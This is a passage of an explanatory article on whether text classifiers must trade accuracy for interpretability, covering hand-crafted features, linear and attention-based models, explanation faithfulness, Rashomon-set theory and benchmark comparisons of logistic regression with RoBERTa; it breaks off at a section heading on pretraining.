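# Accuracy and interpretability in text classification: hand-crafted features, deep networks and attention

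## What the trade-off claims and which classifiers it compares

Text classification assigns texts to categories from a fixed list. Mail programs separate spam from other messages, newspapers file stories under politics or sport, and shops sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Since the 1990s, most text classification systems have relied on machine learning. People label a collection of texts by hand, and a program uses these examples to derive a rule for labelling new ones. The labels are partly a matter of judgement. In *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani gives the example of a news story about Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie. The story could go under politics, jazz, both or neither, and experts disagree over such cases fairly often.

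The learned rule can be a sum that a person could check by hand, or a deep network with millions of internal numbers that a reader can't interpret. The network often labels more texts correctly. Many researchers have concluded that accuracy and interpretability trade off, so anyone who wants reasons must accept more errors. Whether they are right depends on how each kind of classifier arrives at a label and on what should count as a reason.

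### A review as a list of features

The one-sentence review "The plot is thin, but the film is never dull" should be labelled "positive", because the reviewer liked the film. A classifier works on numbers, and a hand-crafted feature is a number that a person chose to compute from the text using a known rule.

Word counts are the simplest kind of feature. The review has ten words, eight of them different, with "the" and "is" occurring twice and the other six once. These counts, with a zero for every other word in the vocabulary, make up a bag of words. The bag ignores word order, so "The film is thin, but the plot is never dull" has the same counts. An n-gram, a run of n adjacent words, keeps a little of the order. The review contains nine two-word runs, or bigrams, among them "never dull". But there are far more bigrams than words, and most are rare. Early experiments with phrases as features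 gave mixed results, and Sebastiani cites the explanation that phrases carry more meaning than single words but have worse statistics, because each one appears in fewer documents.

Raw counts also give common words too much influence. TF-IDF corrects for this by multiplying a word's count in a document by log(N/n), where N is the number of training documents and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose there are 1,000 training reviews, and one review contains "the" twice and "film" and "dull" once each. If "the" occurs in all 1,000 reviews, its value is 2 × log(1) = 0. If "film" occurs in 500 and "dull" in 20, their values are about 0.69 and 3.91 (with natural logarithms), so "dull" counts for more than five times as much as "film".

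A word-list score uses knowledge from outside the training texts. Someone draws up lists of favourable and unfavourable words, and the score is the number of favourable words in the text minus the number of unfavourable ones. With "thin" and "dull" on the unfavourable list, this review scores −2, even though it is favourable. Counts, TF-IDF values and word-list scores are all lexical features, which means they concern which words occur.

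Syntactic features describe grammar. One is the share of words that are adjectives, here two in ten, or 0.2. Another is the depth of the parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. The longest chain in this review runs from "thin" to "dull" to "film" to "the", a depth of three links. Neither number is closely related to whether the reviewer liked the film, but such features are more useful for tasks that depend on how a text is written. Lagutina and Lagutina, in *A Survey of Models for Constructing Text Features*, list studies that used parse-tree depth to detect fake news and to grade essays.

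### How a linear classifier adds them up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w and adds the products and a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Logistic regression, a common version, converts the total z into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and predicts "positive" when the probability exceeds 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to make the labels of the training texts as probable as possible. The calculation below applies invented weights to the review.

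| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thin" | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| "dull" | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| "never dull" | 1 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Word-list score | −2 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Share of adjectives | 0.2 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Parse-tree depth | 3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Constant | | | +0.2 |
| Total | | | +0.6 |

A total of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.65, so the label is "positive". Without the bigram, the total would be −2.4 and the probability 0.08. Giving "never" alone a positive weight instead would correct the label for this review but make "never funny" score too high, which is one reason sums over single words are inadequate.

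The last column accounts for the whole decision, because nothing else entered into it. The weights also describe how the classifier behaves on texts in general. In a worked example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), each favourable word adds 2.5 to the total and each unfavourable word subtracts 5, so one unfavourable word cancels two favourable ones. Being able to read the weights this way is a large part of why people still use the method. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, uses TF-IDF and linear classifiers because each token then has exactly one weight, even though the classifier ignores word order beyond short n-grams.

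Reading the weights still takes some care. In the table, "dull" counts twice, once as a word and once through the word list, so its own weight understates its influence. Retraining without the word list would probably make the weight of "dull" drop further. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a similar medical example, in which the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

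### What a deep network does with the same review

A deep network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training sets these numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single number, such as the 57th in the vector for "dull", and usually nobody can find one.

At this stage, "dull" has the same vector after "never" as after "always". For each position i, the next layers, called the encoder, compute a new vector hᵢ that also depends on the context. A recurrent network does this by processing the text word by word and updating a running vector at each step. The best-known design is the LSTM (long short-term memory). A bidirectional version processes the text in both directions and joins the results, so each hᵢ reflects the words on both sides.

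Pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa process all the words in a text together rather than one at a time. Each of their dozen or more layers computes a new vector for every position by taking a weighted mixture of the vectors from all positions and processing it further. Developers first train the network on large amounts of unlabelled text, for instance by having it fill in hidden words, and then adapt it to the task with labelled examples. They can also skip the adaptation and prompt a large language model for a label, though Jurafsky and Martin warn that the model may be unable to explain its choice.

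However the vectors hᵢ come about, the classifier needs one vector for the whole text. Attention pooling is a way to get it. A small trained component gives each position a score sᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The summary vector is the weighted sum of the position vectors, and the prediction depends on that summary alone:

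c = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

p = σ(w·c + b)

Attention comes from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* so that their network would not have to compress a long sentence into a single fixed-length vector. This improved translations, especially of long sentences. They also noticed that people could inspect the attention weights. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weights matched "zone" with "Area", although "zone" comes first in the French phrase and "Area" comes last in the English one.

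Attention is appealing as a way to explain classification because the last step is linear. This means w·c equals Σᵢ aᵢ(w·hᵢ), a decomposition that *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) writes out. The prediction is therefore a sum with one term per word, much like the table above, which makes it tempting to shade each word by its weight aᵢ and treat the shading as an explanation of the prediction.

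Attention weights differ from the table in two ways. First, they have no sign. The direction in which a word pushes the prediction depends on w·hᵢ, which the shading leaves out. Second, hᵢ represents the word in its context, not the word alone. Suppose "dull" gets a weight of 0.5, but its vector also reflects the preceding "never" and pushes the prediction towards "positive". A reader will probably think the word counted against the film. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights should count as reasons despite these differences. Transformers complicate the question further, because the smaller standard version of BERT has 144 sets of attention weights (twelve in each of twelve layers) and no obvious rule for which to show.

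### Readable models, explained models and faithful explanations

The linear classifier can be read directly because its computation is also its explanation. For an opaque network, people often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. *ClinStructor* (2025), a paper on clinical notes, names LIME and SHAP among the main methods for text. LIME deletes words from the review at random, records the network's prediction for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the words according to how much each one changes it, averaged over many combinations of the other words. Both methods give each word a score without altering the network, so its accuracy stays the same.

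Networks with a built-in explanation fall between these two. Some use attention. Others are select-then-predict models, in which one part picks a rationale (the piece of text given as the reason for the label) and another part classifies from the rationale alone. Still others use a concept bottleneck, where every prediction passes through a layer of named quantities, such as "praises the acting" or "mentions a price".

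Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating two senses in which an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what led to the model's decision. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction about reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasons.

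People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg think built-in explanations need checking too, even when a model is called "inherently interpretable". They also doubt that any explanation of a deep network can be perfectly faithful, and would rather have researchers measure how faithful a given one is.

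### How researchers score predictions and explanations

Accuracy is the share of test texts that get the right label. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 reviews are positive, a classifier that labels every review positive has 90% accuracy but finds none of the negative ones. F1 is a stricter measure that combines precision and recall for a given class. Precision P is the share of texts given the class's label that belong to the class, and recall R is the share of texts in the class that get the label. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, with a rare class counting as much as a common one. The classifier in the example has an F1 of 0.95 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47.

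The choice of measure can change the size of the accuracy gap, the difference in test performance between a readable classifier and the best opaque one on the same data. Suppose a test set has 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, and one classifier labels them all positive. A rival that finds five of the negative reviews and wrongly labels three positive ones negative has an accuracy of 92%, a lead of two points. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, is 0.76, a lead of 28 points. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. On a few hundred test texts, a lead of one or two points may also be luck, so Jurafsky and Martin advise redrawing the test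 set at random thousands of times to see how easily such a lead could arise by chance.

For rationales the usual tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

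sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a network gives the review a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and the rationale is "never dull". Without those two words the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only those two words it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the rationale were only "dull", the network might give it a probability of 0.10. Sufficiency would then be 0.80, which would show that the rationale was missing "never". Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the model more confident.

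Methods such as attention and LIME score every word instead of picking out a passage, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and average the results. They also report what random scores would achieve, and the results are hard to interpret without that comparison. Random scores gave a sufficiency of 0.33 on movie reviews. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, they gave 0.005, which looks almost perfect. This is probably because the network there, which was poor, with a macro-F1 of 0.47, gave nearly the same output whatever text it received. Another weakness is that removing words can leave text unlike anything in the training data, such as "The plot is thin, but the film is", so part of any drop may come from the oddness of the text.

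### The trade-off claim and two replies

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses language as an example of the trade-off. It argues that the structure of language is unknown and highly complex, so capturing it takes a very flexible model such as a transformer, and that a model that complex is by definition uninterpretable. Strictly, this is a trade-off between interpretability and flexibility. It becomes one between interpretability and accuracy only if the texts contain the extra patterns that a flexible model can represent and those patterns help predict the label, which may not be the case for some tasks.

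Lipton finds no agreed meaning for "interpretable" and distinguishes several. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if every input and weight has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if its training procedure is well understood, for example because it provably arrives at a single solution. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with tens of thousands of word features is no more simulatable than a compact network, and one built on heavily engineered features loses decomposability, though it often needs such features to perform as well as the network. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are strictly more interpretable than deep ones, and asks anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to define the term first. He does not deny that transparency can reduce accuracy,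 and he warns against giving up predictive power merely to reassure institutions that distrust new methods.

The difficulty remains. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) mentions a set of interpretability criteria under which decision trees ranked near the bottom, even though they are the textbook example of a readable model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. She criticises a much-copied chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, partly from free-text repair tickets. The methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.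 Interpreting the results and correcting the data in response brought much larger gains. In criminal justice, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors.

She finds post-hoc explanations inadequate. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. For high-stakes decisions she wants models that are interpretable from the start, and she suggests a rule against deploying a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view of faithfulness is a partial answer to her, since an approximation with known limits may be good enough for many uses, but it is a weaker answer when someone's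 liberty depends on a case the explanation gets wrong.

It is less clear how far Rudin's argument applies to text. She makes it chiefly for structured data "with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features", such as a person's age or number of arrests. For a review, someone has to build the features, and it is an open question how much meaning is lost when a phrase like "never dull" is turned into a row of counts.

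To close the gap between accuracy and interpretability, a classifier must be as accurate as the best opaque one on the same texts, and its explanations must be faithful. A linear classifier with a manageable number of features has faithful explanations but may not be accurate enough. BERT with LIME keeps BERT's accuracy, but the explanations may not be faithful. Built-in explanations are meant to provide both, but achieving one is little evidence of the other. An LSTM with attention can be more accurate than the same LSTM without it and still less accurate than a pretrained transformer, and readers may find its highlighted words convincing even when the prediction depends on other words.

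## What theory predicts about the cost of readable features

Turning a review into word counts discards word order, and a linear classifier can only weight the counts and add them up. Both steps can reduce accuracy. Phrases of one or two words are enough to show the loss from adding weighted counts.

### Four phrases that defeat a sum of single words

Suppose "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. A linear classifier on single words has three weights and a constant b, and it predicts "positive" when the total is above zero. To label all four phrases correctly, it must satisfy four inequalities:

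- "good": w(good) + b > 0
- "not bad": w(not) + w(bad) + b > 0
- "bad": w(bad) + b < 0
- "not good": w(not) + w(good) + b < 0

Subtracting the first inequality from the fourth gives w(not) < 0, and subtracting the third from the second gives w(not) > 0. These contradict each other, so the classifier gets at least one phrase wrong however long it trains. It can get the other three right. For example, with weights of +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and +2 for "not", and b = 0, it misclassifies only "not good".

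The errors come from adding a separate effect for each word. A decision tree that tests for "not" and then for "good" labels all four phrases correctly from the same word counts, because it lets the effect of one word depend on another. Statisticians call this an interaction.

Bigrams build the interaction between adjacent words into the features, which is why *N-gram-Based Low-Dimensional Representation for Document Classification* (2014) recommends n-grams for judging sentiment. Suppose the weights are +1 for "good", −1 for "bad", 0 for "not", −2 for "not good" and +2 for "not bad". The totals are then +1 for "good" and "not bad" and −1 for "bad" and "not good", so all four labels are right.

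The contradiction returns with "not very good", because its bigrams are "not very" and "very good". Compared with "very good", it has two extra features, "not" and "not very", whose weights must add up to a negative number to make the label negative. But "not very bad" differs from "very bad" by the same two features, and their sum must be positive to make that label positive. Trigrams solve this case but fail on "not really very good".

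"Hardly good" fails for another reason. It is a bigram, so a suitable weight exists, but the classifier can learn that weight only from training texts that contain "hardly good", not from examples of "not good". If the pair never occurs in training, the classifier can only add the weights of "hardly" and "good", and the original four inequalities apply again with "hardly" in place of "not".

A person can also write a rule for negation. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, put a NOT tag on every word between a negation word and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" in "not very good" was a different feature from plain "good". Removing the tags reduced performance only slightly on average on their 1,400 film reviews. *Fast and accurate sentiment classification using an enhanced Naive Bayes model* (2013) lists a similar rule among the significant contributors to its accuracy.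 The derivation proves that errors must occur on certain phrases, but how much they lower accuracy depends on how often those phrases decide a label.

### Longer phrases have fewer examples

Longer n-grams could in principle cover every such phrase, but there are too many possible n-grams for a text collection to contain most of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million bigrams and a trillion trigrams, while a collection of a million words contains at most a million n-grams of any one length.

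In one set of tweets, *Twitter Sentiment Analysis System* (2018) counted 181,232 different words and 1,954,953 different bigrams. There were about eleven times as many bigrams as words, though only about one in 17,000 of the possible word pairs appeared. Most of the bigrams were too rare to be useful, and the system kept the 10,000 most common. Pang and colleagues had a similar problem with single words. They dropped every word that occurred fewer than four times and still had 16,165, more than eleven for each review. With more weights than training texts, a linear classifier can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights are right.

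### Unseen words, synonyms and pretraining

A linear classifier ignores a word that never occurs in the training texts, because it has no learned weight for that word. Naive Bayes, a simple method that multiplies word probabilities, would give the word a probability of zero in every class, so every class would score zero. *Fast and accurate sentiment classification using an enhanced Naive Bayes model* describes the usual remedy, which is to add a small number to every count. The new word then has the same probability in every class and doesn't affect the label.

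Synonyms cause a milder version of this problem. In a bag of words, "superb" and "splendid" are as unrelated as "superb" and "Tuesday". If 200 labelled reviews contain "superb" and two contain "splendid", the weight for "splendid" is little better than a guess. If a network instead represents the two words by vectors u and v and scores them as w·u and w·v, the scores differ by w·(u − v). This difference is small when the vectors are close, so the 200 reviews with "superb" also improve the score for "splendid".

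In a pretrained transformer, words such as "superb" and "splendid" have similar vectors before the labelled training begins, because they appear in similar contexts in the unlabelled text. That text also contains many uses of "hardly", and many words that appear in no labelled review.

Some of the accuracy gap may therefore come from the additional text BERT was trained on rather than from its opacity. BERT differs from a linear classifier trained on 1,000 reviews in both the type of model and the amount of training text. Comparing the linear classifier with an LSTM trained from scratch on the same 1,000 reviews would isolate the effect of model type. A word list can partly make up for the difference in training text, since it gives a readable classifier a little outside knowledge.

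### What fixed features leave out

"Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, once each, so no classifier that uses only word counts can label both correctly, not even a decision tree. If such pairs made up 4% of all reviews, half of them positive, every classifier of this kind would have an error rate of at least 2%, even if human readers made no mistakes.

The general argument is short. Let x be a text and φ(x) its features. Any rule g that works on the features is also a rule for the text: compute φ(x), then apply g. The best rule for the text has to do at least as well as all of these, so

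lowest error from x ≤ lowest error from φ(x)

The Bayes error is the lowest error that any rule could achieve. A fixed set of features can raise it but never lower it.

*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that the loss is zero exactly when no feature value arises both from a text that is more likely positive and from one that is more likely negative. Features can therefore discard a great deal of information without any loss. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) gives the extreme case of a transformation that has only as many values as there are classes and still leaves the Bayes error unchanged.

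The loss also has an upper limit. *Pando* (2026), a paper on interpretability methods, proves that for two classes, extra information can raise the best possible accuracy by no more than the average amount by which it changes the probability of a label. Suppose someone knew the features of a review and then read the whole text. If that changed the probability of "positive" by 0.03 on average, the best possible accuracy using only the features would be at most three percentage points lower than with the full text.

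None of this favours deep networks, because an attention network computes its summary vector from the text and can also lose information. But training adjusts what the vector keeps, whereas a person chooses the word counts in advance.

The Bayes error also assumes that the best rule is known, but in practice a program has to find a good one from limited data. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a study of how well an observer can identify websites from encrypted traffic, states the same inequality and explains why researchers use features anyway. When the data is noisy and comes from a very large space, estimates based on the raw data improve too slowly. On a real dataset, features that lose information can therefore give a lower error than the raw data.

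### When a restriction raises or lowers error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set out the conditions for this without defining interpretability at all. Someone marks certain classifiers in a set H as interpretable, and training must choose one of those. The marking may depend on the task and the audience but not on the training data. The error of the chosen classifier then has two parts:

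error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the lowest error of any classifier in the permitted set. Estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a classifier using a finite sample. Restricting the set can't reduce approximation error, but it may reduce estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

For the second part, Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard bound proportional to √((V + log(1/δ))/m), where m is the number of training texts and δ is the chance that the bound fails. V is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of texts that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

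| Training texts | Flexible set | Readable set |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% + 9% = 14% | 8% + 3% = 11% |
| 2,000 | 5% + 4.5% = 9.5% | 8% + 1.5% = 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 5% + 0.9% = 5.9% | 8% + 0.3% = 8.3% |

The readable set is more accurate than the flexible set with 500 texts but less accurate with 50,000. With unlimited data, it can at best match the flexible set's accuracy, and only if its approximation error is as low.

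For text, the flexible set may catch up with fewer examples than the table suggests. If it contains a nearly perfect classifier, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m, much faster than the table assumes. The table also leaves out pretraining. A pretrained transformer adapted to 500 labelled reviews has already learned most of what it uses from other data, so the small-sample advantage of readable models is more certain over networks trained from scratch than over pretrained ones.

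Requiring a readable form can also make a good classifier hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions joined by "and". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can learn rules in this form, even if one of them fits the data perfectly. A fast algorithm can learn an equivalent rule that joins many three-way "or" conditions with "and", but 100 yes-or-no features give eight million candidate conditions, and the resulting rule may be too long to read. Rudin accepts that finding the best readable model is computationally hard in general, but replies that good algorithms can often solve the cases that matter, and that one found the best short rule list for the Florida rearrest data in under a minute.

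How large the approximation error has to be depends on the task. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study decision trees built from a fixed stock of simple yes-or-no questions, and they prove that only three cases exist for any target rule:

- Trees cannot come arbitrarily close to the rule on all data.
- Trees can come as close as anyone likes, but no depth limit set in advance for a given accuracy works for all data.
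- One fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy and all data.

If the questions are about which words occur, the four negation phrases fall under the third case, with a depth of two, while distinguishing "good, not bad" from "bad, not good" falls under the first. The theorem addresses whether a tree exists but not how to find it. Even a tree of fixed depth may be too deep for anyone to read.

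### The Rashomon-set argument

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) puts the issue simply: the trade-off arises when no interpretable model exists among the accurate ones. Rudin thinks that one often does. She starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose training error L(f) is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest:

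L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

If this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a readable model.

To conclude that a large Rashomon set contains readable models, we have to assume that every complex model has a simpler one close to it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates that, under this assumption, a Rashomon set with room for four separate neighbourhoods contains at least four simpler models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, examined 52 public datasets and found the same pattern in all of them. As models became more complex, their training error fell at first and then levelled off, while the accurate models became a smaller share of those available.

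Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute the set's large size to random noise in the labels. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases and someone flips 20% of the labels at random, it will be wrong on 23%. Its errors also vary more from one sample to another, which makes the training data a poorer guide to new cases. An analyst who checks performance on held-out data will see the problem and switch to simpler models, a larger share of which are nearly as good as the best. When the researchers added label noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower decision trees.

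### From tables to raw text

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared readable and opaque models on 13 tabular datasets from OpenML, a public repository. Eight of the datasets were for classification. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Four opaque models averaged 0.917, a readable additive model reached 0.900, and a linear model reached 0.883. The additive model has a curve for each column and adds up their values, so a person can inspect it one graph at a time. Selbæk and Hammer say their results give some evidence against Rudin's view, because the readable model loses accuracy. The loss is only 0.017, though, and interpretable models lost no accuracy in the credit-scoring competition that Rudin cites.

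None of these datasets contains raw text. The closest, spambase, describes 4,601 emails by 57 ready-made numbers, so the opaque models couldn't use word order either. The additive model's gain over the linear one may not carry over to text. Its curves closed half of the gap between the linear model and the opaque ones, but a feature that records only whether a word occurs has two values, which a straight line already fits. Curves don't resolve the negation contradiction either, since adding "not" would still have to both raise and lower the total. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between columns, and negation is an interaction of this kind.

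Rudin (2025) limits the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She describes vision and language as "non-noisy" problems, on which neural networks dominate and the Rashomon effect may be weaker. This seems too broad for text classification, where experts often disagree about labels. Noise in the outcome probably matters more than whether the input is text. Her New York grid project also used free text, but complex methods had no real advantage there because manhole fires and explosions are hard to predict from any record.

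A harder problem is that a simple model of raw text may not be readable. A rule that uses three columns of a table makes sense because each column means something, but a rule about the 57th word of a review would mean nothing. Rudin similarly says that sparsity makes no sense for the pixels of an image. The simpler model in a large Rashomon set of networks might be a smaller network that is just as opaque. Someone has to build readable features first. The argument then covers only models that use those features, and these models can't recover information that the features left out.

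A network could compute the features instead. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and presents language models that match opaque equivalents while meeting formal conditions for interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a layer of named concepts reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with model size. These results are compatible with the information-loss argument, because a network that reads the full text can preserve whatever the label depends on. However, a reader must trust an opaque computation of each concept.

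Direct evidence about Rashomon sets for text is scarce. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports that earlier methods for computing them all handled two-class problems on tabular data, and it extends them to images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests an indirect check, running many kinds of algorithm on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. For text, the comparison has to include a pretrained transformer that reads the full text. If logistic regression, boosted trees and a support vector machine all reached 85% on TF-IDF values, that would suggest there are many good models of TF-IDF values. But if a transformer then reached 93% on the same reviews, all three would fall outside any Rashomon set with a margin of a few points.

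## Benchmarks that run simple and deep classifiers on the same texts

Theory doesn't determine the size of the accuracy gap, because the gap depends on how often negation, rare words or outside knowledge decide the label of a real text. Researchers measure it by training simple and deep classifiers on the same texts. Those who introduce a new network usually include such a comparison, but they have little reason to tune the linear classifier well. Benchmarks by people with no network to promote are more informative. The interpretable classifiers in these benchmarks nearly always use words or short n-grams, without grammatical or stylistic features.

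### Five tasks and twenty datasets

Reusens, Stevens and colleagues at KU Leuven compared eleven classifiers in *Evaluating Text Classification*. They used 20 English datasets, four for each of five tasks, and did 42,800 runs. The simplest classifier was logistic regression on TF-IDF values and the most complex was RoBERTa, with a bidirectional LSTM in between. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

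| Task | Dataset | Logistic regression | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Gossipcop (headlines) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | CoAID (Covid-19 articles) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| | LIAR (political statements) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| | McIntire (election articles) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Topic | 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | AG News | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| | Web of Science (papers) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
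| | BBC (news) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Emotion | TweetEval (tweets) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| | CARER (tweets) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| | Silicone (dialogue) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| | MELD (lines from *Friends*) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Favourable or not | IMDb (film reviews) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| | SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| | Movie Review (film review sentences) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
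| | Customer Reviews | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Sarcasm | iSarcasm (short texts) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| | SemEval (tweets) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| | Sarcasm News Headlines | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| | GENsarc (online posts) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Logistic regression and RoBERTa both average 0.71 over all 20 datasets, but their scores differ widely on some of them. RoBERTa leads by 6 to 14 points on seven datasets, including all three sets of film reviews, and trails by 9 to 20 points on Silicone, Customer Reviews, iSarcasm and SemEval.

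On those four datasets, RoBERTa seems to have predicted the most common class for nearly every text. On Silicone, all ten trained copies gave the same label to more than 90% of the texts. On iSarcasm and SemEval, they almost always predicted "not sarcastic". A two-class classifier that never predicts one class can't have a macro-F1 above 0.5, and RoBERTa scored 0.46 and 0.44 on these two datasets. On Customer Reviews, its accuracy was decent but every other measure was poor, which suggests the same problem.

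Reusens and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa did poorly because its pretraining data contained too little sarcasm. But it beat logistic regression by eight points on GENsarc, which is a sarcasm dataset. The training settings are a more likely cause. The team weighted errors on rare classes more heavily when training logistic regression, and it lists no such setting for RoBERTa. This difference can't explain the result on SemEval, whose classes aren't imbalanced, but training may have failed there because the dataset has only 4,601 tweets. Without the four datasets, RoBERTa leads by 3.5 points on average.

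The collapses also distort the study's main conclusion, that logistic regression does not differ significantly from the LSTM or RoBERTa. That conclusion is based on average ranks of 3.56 for the LSTM, 4.14 for RoBERTa and 4.83 for logistic regression, where only differences above 1.69 count as significant. Each collapse puts RoBERTa last or joint last on F1, which improves the simple models' ranks. On accuracy alone, which a collapse barely lowers when one class is very common, RoBERTa ranks first and logistic regression fourth. The test is also weak. For a single measure on 20 datasets, it detects a difference only if two classifiers are 3.38 places apart out of eleven, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that they are equally good.

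Reusens and colleagues removed stop words (very common words) and punctuation from the texts they gave to logistic regression, a linear classifier, but gave the deep networks the raw text. This probably hurt logistic regression. Standard English stop-word lists include "not", so this step may have removed many negations before training.

Even so, the differences between tasks are believable. On the four topic datasets, RoBERTa leads by three points at most and trails on two, presumably because a news story's vocabulary reveals its subject. On single sentences from film reviews, it leads by 10 and 13 points. Two other teams found almost the same gap on the Movie Review sentences. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 76 for a linear classifier and 89 for RoBERTa. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*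 (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review that now covers work up to May 2026, reports accuracies of 76 and 89.

### How much of the gap comes from pretraining

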